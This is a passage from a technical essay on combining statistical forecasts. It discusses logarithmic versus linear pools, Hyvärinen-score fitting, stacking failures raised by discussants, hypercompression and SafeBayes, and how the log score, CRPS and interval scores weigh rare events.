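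One bad member can lower a logarithmic pool's score much more than a linear pool's. Suppose there are two models, and the one with a weight of 0.1 gives the outcome e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the density that the other does. The linear pool then scores at most 0.11 nats below the better model, while the logarithmic pool scores 10 nats below it, less the fixed gain from normalization.

Fitting the weights by log score requires C(w), which is often intractable. Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Locking and Quacking*, avoid it with the Hyvärinen score, which uses only derivatives of the log density:

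$$\mathcal H(y;p)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log p(y)+\Big(\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y)\Big)^2 .$$

The Hyvärinen score depends only on derivatives of the log density, so the normalizing constant of a log-linear pool drops out. Lower scores are better. If the pool gives N(3,1) weight w and N(4,1) weight 1 − w, its mean is 4 − w and its score at an observation y is (y − 4 + w)² − 2. The average score is lowest when the pool's mean equals the sample mean, so a sample mean of 3.4 gives w = 0.6.

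They tested the method with two normal models, one with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the other with mean 0 and an unknown variance. In the four cases they tried, the true distribution matched only the first model, only the second, both or neither. With 200 training observations and 100 repetitions, the logarithmic pool was among the best of six methods, including BMA and stacking, by log score in every case. The design favours the logarithmic pool, though, because a logarithmic pool of normal densities is itself normal, and the true distribution was always normal.

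Yao, Carvalho and colleagues also note that the Hyvärinen score works only for continuous outcomes and uses the data less efficiently than the log score when the log score is available. They add that simulating from the finished pool is usually not straightforward.

### Candidates that are all wrong in the same way

Merlise Clyde gave two examples in which stacking fails because of the list of candidates. In one, the truth is N(42,1) and all eight candidates have means of at most 8. Changing the method of combination does not help, because quantile averages and logarithmic pools with weights that sum to one also have means of at most 8. Clyde pointed instead to a method that Raftery and colleagues developed for weather forecasts in 2005, which replaces each candidate's mean μ_k with a_k + b_kμ_k and learns a_k and b_k from data. In this example, adding 34 to the mean of N(8,1) gives the true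 distribution. Many combinations of corrections and weights would fit equally well, but this matters only to someone who wants to interpret them.

In the other example, each model is a regression on one variable, and a mixture averages the variables' effects instead of adding them. The forecasts N(A,2) and N(B,2) above are the simplest case, since their mixture has mean (A + B)/2 but the correct mean is A + B. Giving each forecast a weight of 1 would work for point forecasts but not for densities. Clyde noted that the bias corrections would have no effect here.

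William Weimin Yoo, another discussant, suggested averaging the logarithms of the candidates' Fourier transforms, which can reproduce sums of independent effects. In the simplest case, where the weights are 1, this gives N(A + B, 4). The mean is now right, but the variance is four times the true variance because each candidate's variance already includes the effect it leaves out. The expected log score is −1.74, worse than the mixture's. Predictive synthesis, which can regress the outcome on both forecasts, would recover N(A + B, 1).

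Yao and colleagues agreed with Clyde that stacking "can do nothing better than the optimal linear combination from the model list". They had argued in the paper that a long list should have mixtures close enough to the truth. That is reasonable if the list grows to include better models. For instance, adding N(3.3,1) to the running example reduces the best mixture's loss to less than 0.005 nats. But if every model on the list is a one-variable regression, no mixture of them adds the variables' effects together, however long the list is.

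### A good log score with a bad regression function

Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide objected to the score rather than the mixture. They constructed an example in which a forecast with a good log score gives a poor estimate of how the outcome depends on the input:

1. Toss a fair coin for each observation. On heads, draw the input Z uniformly between −1 and 1 and the outcome Y from N(0,1). On tails, set both to exactly zero.
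2. Fit 30 regressions of Y on polynomials in Z, the largest of degree 30. Each assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input.
3. Combine the models using 50 observations, about half of which are at the point (0,0).

The average outcome is zero at every input, and even the simplest model can represent that. All the models are wrong about the noise, which has variance 1 when the coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. The closest single density in any of them has mean zero and variance 1/2.

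BMA nevertheless gave nearly all its weight to models close to the largest until there were about 60 observations, and its estimated curve at n = 50 was far from zero. Stacking's curve was better but still had spurious bends. Stacking caught up with SafeBayes, the method Grünwald and de Heide prefer, at about 80 observations, and BMA at about 120.

They call the cause hypercompression, which means that a model's predictive distribution can have a better log score than any single density in the model. This can happen because the predictive distribution averages over many parameter values, and an average of bad densities can be closer to the truth than the best individual one. Stacking uses the same effect when it mixes N(3,1) and N(4,1), but here the mixing happens inside one model. The polynomials that fit the data all pass close to (0,0) and disagree elsewhere. Averaging over them gives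 a forecast that is narrow at Z = 0 and wide at other inputs, which resembles the true noise even though no single density in the model does.

A rough calculation shows how much this can raise the expected log score. Suppose a forecast is N(0, 0.01) at Z = 0, and elsewhere has a variance of 2 and a mean that is wrong by 0.7. Its expected log score is −0.13, compared with −1.07 for the closest single density, whose mean is correct everywhere. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the repeated point at zero. For a single normal regression with fixed noise variance, a better expected log score means a lower squared error, but this need not hold for a predictive distribution that averages over many regressions.

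SafeBayes reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually below one:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

It chooses η by predicting each observation from earlier ones, using the loss on the right instead of the usual log loss on the left:

$$-\log\int p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi_\eta(\theta)\,d\theta\ \le\ -\int\log p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi_\eta(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

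The right-hand loss averages the losses of individual parameter values, so mixing bad densities cannot reduce it. It is low only if the posterior concentrates on densities that are good individually. In the example, applying a close variant of this method to the largest model gave a curve near zero.

Grünwald and de Heide found in their simulation that, in a large share of small samples, the fast LOO approximation was unstable and stacking gave no sensible result, whatever the true curve. They therefore redrew the data until the Pareto shape parameter was below 0.5 for every observation, and acknowledged that this selection may introduce bias. All the samples they kept showed overfitting, and selection by LOO gave very similar curves.

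With fifty observations, the largest model also has fewer than two observations per parameter, well below the five that Yao and colleagues found necessary for a good approximation. Computing the LOO densities exactly would show how much of the problem comes from the approximation. The argument about hypercompression does not depend on the approximation, because the rough calculation above uses exact expected scores.

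### Matching the score to the use

Grünwald and de Heide accepted that log-score stacking should work well when forecasts are judged by log score, but the only such task they knew of was data compression. Yao and colleagues replied that the score should depend on the application, and that stacking works with any scoring rule. Someone who wants the regression curve could stack the models' means by squared error. Neither side tested this on the polynomial example, but it would probably favour the simple models there, since all the curves are close to zero at Z = 0 and the flexible ones do worse elsewhere.

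Philip Dawid described how to build a proper score suited to any decision. The forecaster finds the action that would be best if the forecast were true, and the score is the loss from that action once the actual outcome is known. A grocer, for example, could choose the weights that minimize the cost of unsold stock and missed sales.

For forecasts with no single use, the main alternatives to the log score are the CRPS and interval scores. If F is the forecast's distribution function, and l and u are the ends of its central 1 − α interval, they are

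$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx,$$

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

Lower is better for both the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Wadsworth and Niemi call the log score local because it depends only on the density at the outcome, and the CRPS global because it depends on the whole distribution. An interval score depends on just two quantiles.

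The three scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose the outcome is 8, and compare N(0,1) with a forecast that moves 1% of its weight to the much wider N(0,100):

| Score at outcome 8 | N(0,1) | 99% N(0,1), 1% N(0,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −32.9 | −8.1 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 7.44 | 7.39 |
| 90% interval score (lower is better) | 130.4 | 129.7 |

The log score improves by 25 nats, while the CRPS and interval score change by less than 1%. For normal forecasts, the log loss grows with the square of the error far from the centre, while the other two grow only in proportion to the error.

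The choice of score affects how firmly the data determine the weights. With 99 typical outcomes from N(0,1) and one at 8, the best weight on N(0,100) is just over 1% under both the log score and the CRPS. Dropping that model worsens the average log score by about 0.24 nats per forecast but the average CRPS by only 0.0003, so under the CRPS, chance variation in the other 99 outcomes could easily reduce the weight to zero. A forecaster who needs realistic probabilities for disasters should prefer the log score. If the 8 might be a recording error, the CRPS is safer, because one bad value cannot affect its average as much.

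Rescaling the outcome shifts every model's log score by the same constant but multiplies their CRPS by the scaling factor. If a forecaster uses the CRPS to fit one set of weights for flu hospitalisations in both small and large US states, the large states will dominate the weights unless the forecaster rescales the data.

In the running example, the choice of score makes only a modest difference. With unlimited data, the best weight on N(3,1) in a linear pool is 0.60 under squared error or the CRPS, 0.62 under the log score and about 0.68 under the 90% interval score. The weights differ because no mixture of the two candidates matches the true distribution, N(3.4,1), so the best approximation depends on the score. Quantile averaging can reproduce the true distribution, which is optimal under every proper score, so all four scores give a weight of 0.60.

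Yao and colleagues said they were particularly interested in stacking by interval score, which they expected to improve interval estimates, but they did not test it. It would be harder to compute because a linear pool's quantiles are not linear in the weights, so a search using the interval score could stop at a local optimum. The pool's average CRPS is a convex quadratic function of the weights, which avoids this problem.
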